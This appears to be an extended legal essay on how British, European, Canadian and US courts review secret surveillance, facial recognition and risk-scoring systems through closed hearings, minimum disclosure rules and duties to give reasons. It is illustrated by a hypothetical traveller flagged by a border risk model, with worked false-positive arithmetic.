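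In June 2015 the tribunal announced that it had found in the files that GCHQ had kept Amnesty's emails for longer than its own rules allowed, and had selected emails from the Legal Resources Centre in South Africa for examination without following its procedures. The tribunal at first mistakenly named an Egyptian organisation instead of Amnesty. It awarded no compensation. It made no determination in favour of most of the other claimants, so they still did not know whether GCHQ had read their messages.

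### Why Apple's first claim ended without a ruling

The tribunal planned the same kind of hearing for Apple's challenge to the Home Secretary's order over its encrypted storage. On 23 July 2025 it directed the government to agree on assumed facts with Apple. The hearing was to last seven days in early 2026 and also cover the claims by Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals. The campaigners wanted the tribunal to decide first whether the government could keep refusing to confirm or deny the order. According to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025), the judges refused because this would have delayed Apple's case.

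Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* (2025) welcomed the public hearing but objected to having to "sustain the fiction that the order does not exist", arguing that this might prevent the parties from dealing fully with the order's legal effects. The objection has some force, because whether a demand for access to encrypted data is proportionate may depend on exactly which data it covers and what engineers would have to change. A simplified description might leave out those details.

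The hearing never took place, because the order changed. On 1 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new one in September. By several accounts, it covered only British users. Computer Weekly reported that five days after the Financial Times story, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim, with both sides' agreement, because of a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, the UCL legal scholar, suggested that Apple may have thought it unlikely to win against an order limited to British users.

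Companies that might receive similar orders learned little from Apple's case. In *End of Apple's UK encryption dispute sheds little light*, Figueiredo (2026) pointed out that the dispute ended without a ruling or any public detail about the scope of such orders. Privacy International and Liberty continued their challenge, but they had to amend their complaint in February 2026, and their hearing was postponed to December and then to 2027. Since the November 2026 ruling, the parties no longer need to argue as if Apple might not have received an order, though they may still have to make assumptions about its contents.

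A government can therefore avoid a judgment by replacing the order under challenge, whatever its motive. If the new order is narrower, the claimant gains something in practice, but the court doesn't decide whether the old one was lawful.

### Facial recognition and risk scoring

In cases outside the intelligence field, courts have reviewed the rules for several automated systems without learning everything about how the systems worked or whom they had selected.

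| Case | What was public | What stayed secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges, Court of Appeal, 2020 | That South Wales Police scanned faces, and its policies | People on the watchlists; details of the software | Unlawful |
| Thompson and Carlo, High Court, 2026 | A detailed policy; where and when the Metropolitan Police used the cameras | People on the watchlists; intelligence behind some deployments | Lawful |
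| SyRI, District Court of The Hague, 2020 | The law and the types of data | The risk model and its indicators | Unlawful |
| Hesse and Hamburg, German Constitutional Court, 2023 | The two states' laws | Whose data the police had analysed; details of the software | Unlawful |

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs on a police watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use in Cardiff. He was not on a watchlist, and the system almost instantly deleted the data of anyone it did not match, so there was no record of whether it had scanned him. The case could go ahead because the police did not dispute scanning him.

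The Court of Appeal found that the force's rules did not settle whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. One category on the list was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could have meant almost anyone, and the rules had no criteria for choosing places. The judges did not need to see a watchlist to decide this.

Bridges also won on a point about the software. His expert could not test it for racial or sexual bias because the manufacturer kept the details confidential. The judges accepted that the company might have understandable reasons for this, but held that its secrecy did not excuse the police from their own legal duty to look into the risk of bias. This ruling may help other claimants more than the one on watchlists, because Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, only that the force had not taken reasonable steps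 to find out.

The Metropolitan Police faced the next challenge. In February 2024 its cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, whom the police were looking for. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued that May. The force was already reviewing its policy and replaced it in September. They amended their case in November to challenge the new policy, and in December Thompson accepted a settlement over his own stop.

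The new policy was much more detailed than the one in Cardiff. Officers could use the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect infrastructure or certain public events, or where they had specific intelligence about a wanted person. A crime hotspot was an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the increase in it, was in the top quarter for that part of London. The policy also listed who could go on each watchlist, and a senior officer had to decide that each deployment was proportionate.

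The claimants argued that these limits meant little in practice. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85 per cent of London, and later 62 per cent when he counted only roads and paths. The police replied that they could physically use the cameras in hotspots covering only 7.6 per cent.

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's evidence. They reasoned that a policy could cover most of a city and still have clear rules, or cover only a few streets and leave everything to an officer's whim. They also declined to draw conclusions from signs that the police had used the same watchlist in different places, because that concerned how officers applied the policy, not its terms. They dismissed the claim in April 2026. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026)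 reported that the claimants planned to appeal. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that the narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered.

The judges drew a sound distinction. A claimant can bring this kind of challenge without any secret evidence, but the drawback is that evidence about how the system works in practice may then be irrelevant. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the force scanned about 1.7 million faces against watchlists that averaged about 15,500 people. Those numbers would matter to an argument about proportionality, which the claimants chose not to make.

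The Dutch and German judges did consider whether the intrusion was justified. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined up to 17 types of government data, including tax, benefits and housing records, to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union sued the state. The government would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection.

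The court in The Hague left open whether the law was accessible and foreseeable, but held that it failed to strike a fair balance between preventing fraud and protecting privacy, mainly because nobody could check how SyRI reached its results. The judges could not tell exactly what kind of system it was, and the law did not require an independent body to review each project in advance. The people SyRI flagged could not find out why, and the state did not have to tell them that it had processed their data. The government's silence made the system harder to justify, whereas judges in British national security cases often defer to a government that says it cannot reveal more.

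The German case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police automatically search and link their databases to prevent crimes. Police in Hesse had been doing this thousands of times a year with Palantir's software, while Hamburg had not yet started. People whose data the police had analysed would not normally find out, so the Constitutional Court did not require the complainants to prove that it had happened to them. In February 2023 it ruled that both laws violated the constitutional right to control one's personal data, because they allowed very broad analysis without first requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The analysis could include data about witnesses and other people who were not suspects.

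The judges assessed what the laws allowed, not only what the police had done so far, so they did not need to inspect Palantir's code. They struck down Hamburg's law and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest. They also said legislators could allow analysis on weaker grounds if they limited the data and methods more strictly. The police could work out some of the details themselves, as long as they recorded and published them in general terms.

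### What a ruling on the rules cannot settle

Suppose campaigners challenge the border agency's risk model, and the judges assume the agency scores every passenger using booking details. If they find the rules too vague, every passenger's rights have been violated, and the agency has to write better rules or stop scoring passengers. But Nadia still would not know whether the model had flagged her, and the mark on her record might stay. If the judges find the rules lawful, she may be worse off, because the agency can cite the ruling in reply to her complaint.

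The assumed facts could also leave out what went wrong in her case. The campaigners know about booking details, but they may not know that the model compares phone numbers with old investigation files, or that nobody checks when a number changed hands. The agency could agree to the assumed facts without mentioning either. In the GCHQ case, the parties assumed that the NSA had obtained its material lawfully, so nobody tested whether it had. Bernal also notes in *Liberty v GCHQ* that the claimants challenged the intelligence agencies only over some very specific activities. Judges who examine the internal rules in a closed hearing can correct some omissions, but a flaw in the software may not appear in the rules.

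The difficulty is greatest for models that learn from data. With live facial recognition, officers decide who goes on the watchlist, and the software only looks for matching faces, so people can learn most of what they need to know from the policy on who can be listed. A risk model works out for itself which travellers look suspicious. The agency could publish a clear rule that officers must question everyone who scores above 80, leaving them no discretion, but Nadia still wouldn't know what would give her a score of 81.

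The British test is poorly suited to such a rule because it is mainly meant to stop officials from acting arbitrarily. Holgate and Farbey describe arbitrary decisions as those based on whim, caprice, malice or predilection. Software that applies the same calculation to everybody does not fit that description well, even if the calculation is badly wrong. A claimant could argue that the law must also limit what a model may take into account, but the courts in the facial recognition cases did not have to decide this. Nadia could instead argue that the scoring is disproportionate, but she would need to know how often the model is wrong, and the agency has that information.

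The German judges addressed this problem more directly. They warned that a self-learning system could move away from what its programmers intended until officials could no longer follow how it reached its results, so they required special safeguards for such systems in police work. The EU's highest court had gone further for air passengers in 2022, ruling out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. Without such a limit, the border agency could retrain its model every month and keep publishing the same rule, while its reasons for stopping travellers changed each time.

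## Closed hearings and the minimum a person must be told

A closed material procedure lets a judge see secret evidence, such as the border agency's error rates, without showing it to Nadia. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate also sees it and argues on her behalf, but generally may not discuss it with her.

Until 2013, the government usually protected secrets in ordinary civil cases through public interest immunity, which prevents both sides from using the evidence. Ministers complained that they had to settle claims they might have won, because their defence depended on intelligence they couldn't disclose. In *Al Rawi* (2011) the Supreme Court held that judges could not use closed hearings in a damages claim unless Parliament allowed it. Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

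### From application to two judgments

The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), a review by the former High Court judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, sets out how a case proceeds:

1. A party, usually a minister, asks the judge to declare that the case is one in which a party may apply to withhold evidence. The minister must first have considered claiming public interest immunity instead.
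2. The judge checks that the case involves relevant material whose disclosure would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The minister can rely on part of the material at this stage.
3. The Attorney General appoints one or two special advocates. They may talk freely to the claimant until the secret material reaches them.
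4. The government gives the judge and the special advocates everything relevant. The special advocates list what they think the claimant could safely see, the government replies, and the judge rules on whatever they cannot agree. The judge must let the government withhold anything that would damage national security, but must consider ordering a gist.
5. If the judge refuses permission to withhold something, the government can still keep it back. It then cannot rely on the material, and if the material would have helped the claimant, the judge can make the government drop a point or concede it. The government told Ouseley that it had never defied a refusal in this way.
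6. After the arguments over disclosure, the judge must reconsider whether the closed procedure is still fair.
7. The trial takes place partly in public and partly in secret. The judge writes an OPEN judgment and puts any reasoning that would reveal secrets in a CLOSED one.

Closed hearings under the 2013 Act are available only in the higher civil courts, and only to protect national security. Public interest immunity also protects the detection of crime and the country's economic well-being, but a minister cannot get a closed hearing under the Act on those grounds. If the border agency hides its model only because ordinary smugglers might evade it, the agency would have to claim immunity, and the judge would decide the case without the evidence. The same applies to a model that looks for benefit fraud. Closed hearings are also possible by other routes, for example in some immigration appeals,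 employment tribunals and challenges to search warrants.

### What a special advocate can do

Special advocates can cross-examine the government's witnesses in secret, call evidence, argue that the claimant should see more, and ask for further searches. Unlike ordinary lawyers, they need permission to tell the claimant anything about the case once they have seen the secret material, and government staff check each message first. The claimant can still write to them, but without permission they can only acknowledge receipt.

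Ouseley, then a judge, described the limits of the role in 2008. Special advocates can test whether evidence is reliable and consistent, and suggest innocent explanations, but they cannot supply an explanation that only the suspect knows. Nadia's special advocate might read that her phone number once belonged to a man under investigation and guess that the number had changed hands. But the agency could call that speculation, and the special advocate could not ask Nadia when she bought the contract.

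A special advocate who expects a model to be involved can reduce this problem by asking Nadia, before the secret material arrives, for the same dated list of phone numbers, addresses and employers that the IPT could request. If two special advocates are acting, one can read the material while the other stays in contact with her. Later, the judge can approve a question that points her to the issue without revealing the secret. These steps all depend on someone guessing which facts the model used.

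### AF (No 3) and specific allegations

The main British authority on whether a person has a right to be told anything is *AF (No 3)* (2009), which concerned control orders. These orders let the government restrict where terrorism suspects lived, whom they met and when they went out, without a conviction. The men's lawyers argued that a fair hearing required the state to tell each man enough to answer the case against him.

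Four months earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled on the same question in *A v United Kingdom*, a case about foreign terrorism suspects detained without trial in Britain. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quoted the ruling at length. If the state alleges that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who informed on him. But if the open case consists of "general assertions" and the decision depends solely or decisively on secret evidence, he has no fair hearing, because he can't give the special advocate useful information to challenge that evidence.

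Nine Law Lords unanimously applied this to control orders. According to Macdonald (2009) in *New Judgment*, an order based solely or decisively on undisclosed material breaches the right to a fair trial if the suspect doesn't have even a summary of that material. The strength of the secret evidence makes no difference. One of the men in the European case had lost in Britain because the judges thought the secret material could have no innocent explanation, but the European Court still found his hearing unfair. Lawyers call the entitlement to a summary the "irreducible minimum". The state can protect its sources and documents, but it must disclose the substance of the allegation or stop relying on it.

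### Tariq and Ullah

In 2006 the Home Office suspended Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, and withdrew his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in an investigation into a plot to attack transatlantic flights. Nothing suggested that he was involved. Tariq claimed that the Home Office had discriminated against him as a Muslim of Pakistani origin, and an employment tribunal decided to hear part of the evidence in secret.

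In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that Tariq had no absolute right to a gist, because his liberty was not at stake and an independent tribunal with special advocates would still decide his claim. Lord Kerr dissented, arguing that using information to defeat a claim while hiding it from the claimant breached a basic common-law right, which only clear legislation could remove.

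Courts in later cases therefore had to decide which situations resembled AF's and which resembled Tariq's. Amanat Ullah, a Pakistani national, says British forces captured him in Baghdad in 2004 and handed him to the Americans, who held him without charge for ten years. He sued the British government, which settled in December 2019 for a substantial sum without admitting liability. By then, the US Treasury had listed his name as an alias of al-Dakhil, a commander of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba. Ullah says this is a case of mistaken identity. Paying him could have been a crime, so his solicitors asked the National Crime Agency for consent, and it refused.

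Jay (2023), in *Amanat Ullah, R (on the application of) v National Crime Agency*, held that the minimum applied. Government lawyers argued that the agency had only answered a question from the solicitors, but Jay thought the refusal amounted to freezing Ullah's assets. Tariq was different because he had brought a discrimination claim, whereas the agency had restricted Ullah's access to his own money. Jay added that the minimum would not have applied to Ullah's earlier claim for damages over his alleged torture, so Ullah could be entitled to less information in that claim than about the frozen payment.

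The ruling also shows how detailed the disclosure must be. Ullah already knew what al-Dakhil had allegedly done, including the dates and a region he had commanded. Jay ruled that this was not enough, because Ullah "can do no more than proffer a general denial". The OPEN judgment doesn't reveal what was missing, but an obvious candidate is the reason for thinking that Ullah is al-Dakhil, which an account of al-Dakhil's career doesn't provide. Jay described the minimum as having "an epicentre and a periphery". The state must always disclose the centre, but nearer the edge a judge can weigh how useful a detail would be against the risk of revealing it.

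People whom a matching program has confused with someone else have the same problem as Ullah, and his case suggests that they need to know the basis of the match. They may have to wait a long time to learn it, as official figures still listed his case as unfinished two years after the ruling.

### European versions of the minimum

The EU's highest court reached a similar result in *ZZ* (2013). Britain had refused to readmit ZZ, a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived there for years. The tribunal that heard his appeal gave its reasons only in a CLOSED judgment. The EU court held that a state must always tell an EU citizen the essence of the grounds for a decision, but may withhold the evidence for them if disclosure would endanger security. If the state withholds evidence, the national court must consider whether the citizen's inability to comment makes that evidence less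 reliable. This rule would be useful for AI, because a judge could give less weight to a score that nobody outside the agency had been able to question. *ZZ* no longer governs most British cases, since Britain has left the EU.

The European Court of Human Rights took a more flexible approach in *Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020). Romania had ordered two Pakistani students to leave because of secret intelligence, and had told them little more than the numbers of the legal provisions it was applying. By 14 votes to three, the court found a breach of the rule that foreigners who live in a country lawfully must have a chance to contest their expulsion. It asked first whether an independent body had confirmed that secrecy was necessary, and then whether other safeguards made up for it. Four factors counted in particular:

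- how much the students learned about the facts alleged against them;
- whether anyone told them how the procedure worked and what safeguards it had;
- whether they had a lawyer, preferably one who could see the secret file;
- whether an independent authority could examine the evidence and check that it was credible.

The less a person is told, the stronger the other safeguards must be. Romania's safeguards were too weak, partly because the students' lawyers had no security clearance. This approach gives governments more freedom to withhold information than *AF (No 3)* does, since a good special advocate might make up for a summary with little detail. Britain has not ratified the protocol that contains the rule.

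What someone can demand after a model flags them therefore depends largely on what officials do next:

| What follows the flag | Likely minimum |
|---|---|
| Britain restricts a suspect's movements | Enough to answer the allegation (*AF (No 3)*) |
| Britain blocks access to someone's money | The same (*Ullah*) |
| A British employer withdraws security clearance | No guaranteed gist (*Tariq*) |
| An EU state refuses entry to a citizen of another EU state | The essence of the grounds (*ZZ*) |
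| Romania expels a lawful resident | Some facts, or strong safeguards in their place (*Muhammad*) |
| British officers question a traveller whenever she lands | Probably none |

Nadia is in the last row. The agency has acted against her, as the National Crime Agency did against Ullah, but being questioned several times a year is much less serious than losing access to a large sum of money. She would also have to bring the claim herself, which makes her case more like Tariq's. She could still receive a gist, because the judge must always consider giving one. But if any useful gist would damage national security, the judge would probably let the agency withhold it, as the Supreme Court stopped the coroner from releasing hers in the Thompson inquest.

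### Closed hearings in practice

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) covers the year to June 2025. It lists 12 applications by Secretaries of State and one by another minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. Judges made 16 declarations, some in response to earlier applications, and revoked none. Eleven of the 13 new applications came in cases about Afghans who wanted to move to Britain or bring relatives there. None of the case descriptions mentions an automated system, but each is only one line long and would be unlikely to reveal a secret one.

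The 2022 review found a similar pattern. Ministers and others made 54 applications for declarations in the Act's first five years, and judges granted most of them. Judges never used their discretion to refuse a declaration when the legal conditions were met, and they never revoked one. This could mean that the government applies only in strong cases, or that the conditions are too easy to meet.

Ouseley thought the system was broadly doing what Parliament intended. He pointed out that closed evidence can help claimants too. In 2019 the Campaign Against Arms Trade won an appeal over weapons sales to Saudi Arabia, and he concluded it could not have won without the secret material. Under public interest immunity, the judges would never have seen that material and would have presumed that officials had acted properly.

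The review was less reassuring about damages claims. The government had said it needed closed hearings to fight these cases, but it took none to trial during the review period. Many settled after the special advocates and the government had finished arguing about what to disclose, but before the claimant received any disclosure. By then the government's lawyers knew how strong the secret evidence was, while the claimant's lawyers had to guess, and the government kept special advocates out of settlement talks. One claim from those years, against the police in Northern Ireland, eventually reached judgment and failed in 2025, nine years after the police applied for a closed procedure.

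Ouseley recommended that special advocates attend settlement talks, where they could privately challenge how the government was presenting its case. The UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) rejected this, arguing that such talks deal only with open matters. That doesn't answer Ouseley's objection, because a side that has read the secret evidence can use it to set its offer without mentioning it. The government also argued that the talks usually take place in buildings where nobody should discuss secrets, but a secure room could solve that problem.

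Special advocates themselves complained mostly about resources. While Parliament was debating the Act, ministers promised them a searchable database of CLOSED judgments, but it fell out of use. The courts set up a library of paper copies in a secure part of the Royal Courts of Justice, and Ouseley found that no judge, special advocate or government lawyer had ever used it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reported that 25 special advocates, including 16 senior barristers, told the Attorney General in April 2024 that they could not in good conscience take new appointments. The 25 included most of the special advocates in practice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

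The government replied six weeks later, 18 months after the review and on the last day before Parliament dissolved for an election. It promised two databases, more training and an office in Belfast, and agreed to propose a rule letting special advocates raise legal grounds that the claimant doesn't know about. That rule would matter if the advocates discovered from the secret papers that a model had made the selection. Angus McCullough, who had been a special advocate for more than 20 years and acted in Ullah's case, found the reply underwhelming (McCullough 2024, *Washed-up*).

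The Supreme Court suggested a public inquiry as an alternative to the Thompson inquest, but an inquiry may not allow special advocates. The chair of the inquiry into the 1998 Omagh bombing ruled in November 2025 that he could not appoint them, and the High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland dismissed a challenge the following June (*In the Matter of an Application by Michael Gallagher*, 2026). According to Irish Legal News' *NI High Court*, the judges held that the legislation did not permit special advocates where the material included intercepted communications.

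### A model that is right one time in twelve

Suppose Nadia gets a closed hearing. The agency's model screens 1,000,000 travellers, of whom 100 are real targets. It flags 90 per cent of the targets and 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

- Real targets flagged: 90 per cent of 100 = 90
- Other travellers flagged: 0.1 per cent of 999,900 = about 1,000
- Total flags: about 1,090
- Share of flags that are right: 90 ÷ 1,090 = about 8 per cent

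About eleven of every twelve people the model flags are innocent. The model is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that a traveller is a target from one in 10,000 to about one in 12. That could justify a closer look at the file, but it is a weak basis for questioning somebody at every visit for years.

A government witness could truthfully describe this model as 99.9 per cent accurate, since it classifies about 999,000 of the million travellers correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.99 per cent accurate. Judges who hear only the 99.9 per cent figure might think the chance that the agency was wrong about Nadia is one in a thousand, when it is about eleven in twelve.

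If the agency gives her only the gist "you were assessed as a risk", she won't learn that software made the assessment, that most people with the same assessment are harmless, or which facts about her mattered. That gist would fail the test in *AF (No 3)* because all she could do is deny it. Adding "by a computer model" would at least let her lawyers ask about error rates. Adding "partly because of a phone number" would let her produce the contract, but a real smuggler given the same gist would know to change phones.

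This shows why the minimum is hard to apply to AI. The European Court had factual allegations in mind, such as a visit to a training camp. A risk score measures only how closely someone resembles people the agency has worried about before, not anything they did. To give Nadia something she can answer, a judge would have to treat the personal facts behind the score as the allegation. *Ullah* supports this approach, because the claimant there also had to respond to the link between himself and someone else.

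If she gets only the vague gist, her special advocate has to find out how good the evidence is. The advocate should ask for:

1. the number of travellers the model screened and the number it flagged, over the same period;
2. how many flags later proved right, and what the agency counts as proof;
3. the agency's estimate of how many real targets there are, and its basis;
4. the error rate among people flagged for the same reason as Nadia;
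5. how often officials reject a flag;
6. the version of the model that scored her, the data it used and the age of that data.

The third figure can greatly change the answer. If there were only 10 real targets among the million travellers, under 1 per cent of the flags would be right, but with 1,000 targets, nearly half would be. The agency cannot count the targets it misses, so its estimate of this figure may be little more than a guess. The second figure may also be unreliable, because if officers question a flagged traveller and find nothing, the agency might record the result as inconclusive instead of wrong.

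The fourth figure matters most for Nadia. If 200 of the 1,090 flags came from matches with old phone numbers and all 200 were wrong, about 8 per cent of all flags would still be right, but none of the flags on people like her would be. The fifth figure shows whether human review helps. If officials clear nine in ten of the innocent travellers and keep all the real targets, 190 people remain flagged, and nearly half of them are real targets. If officials accept almost every flag, the share of real targets stays at about 8 per cent.

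A special advocate can do these sums alone, but checking how the agency produced the numbers takes a statistician or an engineer. The rules let special advocates call expert witnesses in a closed hearing, but advocates told Ouseley that this power was "largely illusory" and that they had used it in only one set of linked cases. They also wanted to instruct experts who would work only on open material. Ouseley thought the claimant's own lawyers could do that. But Nadia's lawyers would have no reason to hire a statistician if the gist did not mention a model. Even if they hired one, an expert without clearance could not see the agency's figures.

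Ouseley made no recommendation about experts, and the government's reply did not mention them. Many lawyers were unwilling to undergo the security vetting needed to work in the special advocates' support office, and independent data scientists may be unwilling too. The ordinary civil rules allow a High Court judge to appoint a security-cleared expert as an assessor. Otherwise, the agency's witness may be the only person at the hearing who understands the model, leaving nobody to catch mistakes in that witness's figures.

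## The duty to give reasons when the grounds are secret

Courts generally prefer to judge a decision by the reasons the official gave at the time, but in a closed hearing the agency's witness explains it long afterwards. Deeks's *Secret Reason-Giving* surveys the arguments for requiring reasons, and three of them matter most to someone contesting a decision. Officials who must write down their reasons think harder, and sometimes discover that they cannot defend their conclusion. Written reasons also let a court or a senior official check the decision. Finally, giving reasons shows respect for the person, who would otherwise receive only an order. Secrecy undermines each of these purposes to a different degree.

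### When English law requires reasons

English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, although many statutes require them for particular decisions. *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), decided by the House of Lords, is the leading case on when courts will impose a duty that no statute does. Four men were serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary had decided how long each should serve for punishment and deterrence, from 11 to 20 years, and would not say why.

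The judges ruled that the men were entitled to reasons, and Lord Mustill gave two arguments for this. The first was about fairness. Nothing mattered more to a prisoner than the length of the term, yet prisoners were given the figure without explanation. As Lord Mustill put it, "the distant oracle has spoken, and that is that". The second was about the need for review. A prisoner who knew only his crime and his term had virtually no way to find out whether the minister had made a mistake that a court could correct.

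The government argued that the men could work out the reasons from the facts of their crimes. Mustill answered that they knew what evidence the trial court had heard, but not what the minister made of it or whether he had seen anything else. Similarly, Nadia knows where she has flown, but not what the official made of her journeys or that her file contains someone else's phone number.

*Doody* also recognised a right that applies before the decision, separate from any right to reasons afterwards. A person entitled to make representations will very often need the gist of the case against them so that they can try to change the outcome.

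The UK Supreme Court confirmed the *Doody* approach in 2017, in a dispute over planning permission for a large development in protected countryside near Dover. Regulations already required the council to give reasons, but the judges said that fairness would have required them anyway, partly because the councillors had rejected some of their officers' advice. Readers can normally assume that councillors who follow an officer's report agreed with its reasoning, but they can't tell why councillors departed from it unless the council gives reasons.

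Parliament can remove this duty, and the courts have accepted that doing so limits how far they can review a decision. In 1994 Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, challenged an order that excluded him from Great Britain. The statute did not oblige the Home Secretary to give reasons. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1994), the judges accepted that without the information the minister had seen, they could in practice review such an order only in exceptional circumstances.

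Two years later the Court of Appeal found a partial way round a similar statute. The Home Secretary had refused the Fayed brothers British citizenship and did not have to give reasons. According to Magrath (1996), in *Law Report*, the court held that the minister still had to act fairly, which could mean telling an applicant about a concern before deciding. This approach suits secret grounds. Before marking Nadia's record, the agency could ask when she got her phone number, which would help her more than a careful letter of refusal.

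### What makes reasons adequate

The usual test for whether reasons are adequate comes from the House of Lords' *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). A planning inspector had let a Romany woman, Mrs Porter, keep her mobile home on protected land because she was seriously ill and had nowhere else to go. The Court of Appeal wanted a much fuller analysis, but the House of Lords thought nobody could be in doubt about the inspector's reasons.

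In Lord Brown's summary of the law, reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must show why the official made the decision and what the official concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", including how any question of law or fact was settled. They can be brief and need not answer every argument. A challenger must also show that inadequate reasons genuinely and substantially prejudiced them.

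Courts also apply this test outside planning. In a 2020 High Court case published by The National Archives, a housing association called Inclusion complained that its regulator's short notice downgrading it only stated conclusions. The judge rejected the complaint, partly because the regulator had already set out its concerns in months of meetings, letters and calls.

Reasons can be short in cases like these because the readers already know what the argument is about, but Nadia doesn't. The agency tells her in its letter that an official considered her pattern of travel, and a judge who reads the letter in the straightforward way Lord Brown recommended may find it perfectly clear. She would also struggle to prove prejudice, because she cannot say how she would have answered a fact she has never heard of. Reasons should be fuller when someone knows less about the case against them, but secrecy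 makes them shorter.

### Reasons that arrive later

An agency facing a lawsuit has an incentive to improve its reasons. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, decided in 1995, a man who had moved from Greece applied for emergency housing. The council refused after its requests to Greece to confirm his account went unanswered. During the case, an official said the real reason was that he had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its original reason with the new one.

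Judges may therefore accept evidence that clarifies the original reasons, but they generally refuse evidence that contradicts or replaces them. In the Inclusion case, the judge added that reasons produced after a claim has begun need particular care, since people naturally try to strengthen the case for a decision that is being challenged. This caution does not apply to internal logs and meeting notes that officials wrote before the decision. A court can rely on these if they are consistent with what the agency told the person.

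In Nadia's case, the agency's letter cites her travel. If a witness later says that the real reason was a phone number, the rule in *Ermakov* should stop the agency from relying on that new reason. But the file will contain a risk score from before the decision. The agency could argue that the score only adds detail to the reason in the letter, because the model took her travel into account too. Her lawyers could answer that the score was a different reason, but only if they knew it existed.

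Winning on this point may not change the outcome. A 2020 immigration ruling, also published by The National Archives, confirms that an agency can make the decision again and explain it properly. A statute also requires judges to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes a parish council that showed a planning authority's later explanation was suspect but still failed to overturn the decision, partly because the authority had by then made the decision again with proper reasons.

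American law has a firmer rule. In *SEC v Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency itself relied on, so government lawyers could not defend it with better ones. The financial regulator had denied a utility company's managers the same treatment as other shareholders in a reorganisation because they had bought shares while it was going on. It had relied on court rulings about the duties of trustees, which did not support its decision. The regulator then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947, so the managers received a proper explanation but not the treatment they had sought for their shares.

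### Canada's visa refusals

Canadian judges reviewing an official decision begin with the reasons given for it. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate because she considered his parents representatives of a foreign government, whose children do not become citizens by birth. She appears to have relied on a ten-page report by a junior analyst. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada examined that report and found that it had not dealt properly with the statute, its purpose or the earlier cases.

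The Court told judges to ask whether a decision is justified, transparent and intelligible in light of the reasons given. Judges may read the reasons alongside the file, but may not supply better ones when the official's fall short. Reasons must be fuller when the consequences for the person are more serious.

Immigration lawyers have tested this approach against Chinook, an Excel-based tool that Canada's immigration department introduced in 2018. It displays details of many applications in one spreadsheet and offers officers standard wording for refusals. The department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. Officers save their final notes in the main case system, but not the spreadsheets they worked from.

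In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit argued that a refusal could not be found reasonable until the department had explained how the Chinook software affected it. The Federal Court accepted that software had helped assemble the material, but held that an officer had made the decision. The judge would therefore assess whether the refusal was reasonable on the record, whether or not the officer had used AI.

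This can work well for applicants when the reasons are bad. Canadian judges often set aside visa refusals in which stock phrases bear no relation to the applicant's evidence, and they don't need to know where the phrases came from. But it works badly when the reasons look good, because a court relying on the record may not see what influenced the officer. For example, software might attach a warning to an application, and the officer might then find respectable grounds for refusing it. If the department does not keep the spreadsheet that held the warning, the file will contain only the grounds.

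### The No Fly List

The US government bars people on its No Fly List from flights to, from or within the country. Ibraheim Mashal, an American citizen and former Marine, found out he was on it in 2010 when he tried to fly from Illinois to Washington state. Koppuzha (2017) reports in *Secrets and Security* that the government never told him why, and that FBI agents said he could get off the list by becoming an informant.

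Travellers could complain to the Department of Homeland Security. The department replied by letter that it had finished its review, but did not confirm or deny that the traveller was on the list, according to an appeals court opinion on FindLaw. Mashal and 12 others sued. In *Latif v Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that this procedure violated the constitutional right to due process, and that the government had to tell people whether they were on the list and why.

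Silence was unusually hard to justify here because an airline's refusal at the gate had already revealed most of the secret. By contrast, a thorough search doesn't prove that a passenger is on the wider terrorist watchlist, because officers may search people for many reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas noted that people who complain about such searches still learn only that the department has made any corrections it found necessary.

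The D.C. Circuit (2026) described the present No Fly procedure in a case brought by Saad bin Khalid, an American whom the government stopped from flying home from Pakistan in 2019. With the fuller text on FindLaw, it shows what happens after an airline turns away an American citizen or permanent resident:

1. The traveller files a complaint with the department.
2. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) writes to say whether the traveller is on the list, and offers more information.
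3. If the traveller asks for it, the TSA sends an unclassified summary of the evidence.
4. The traveller can reply. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, considers the reply and either removes the name or recommends keeping it.
5. The head of the TSA makes the final decision, which the traveller can challenge in a federal appeals court. The judges may see secret evidence there that the traveller cannot.

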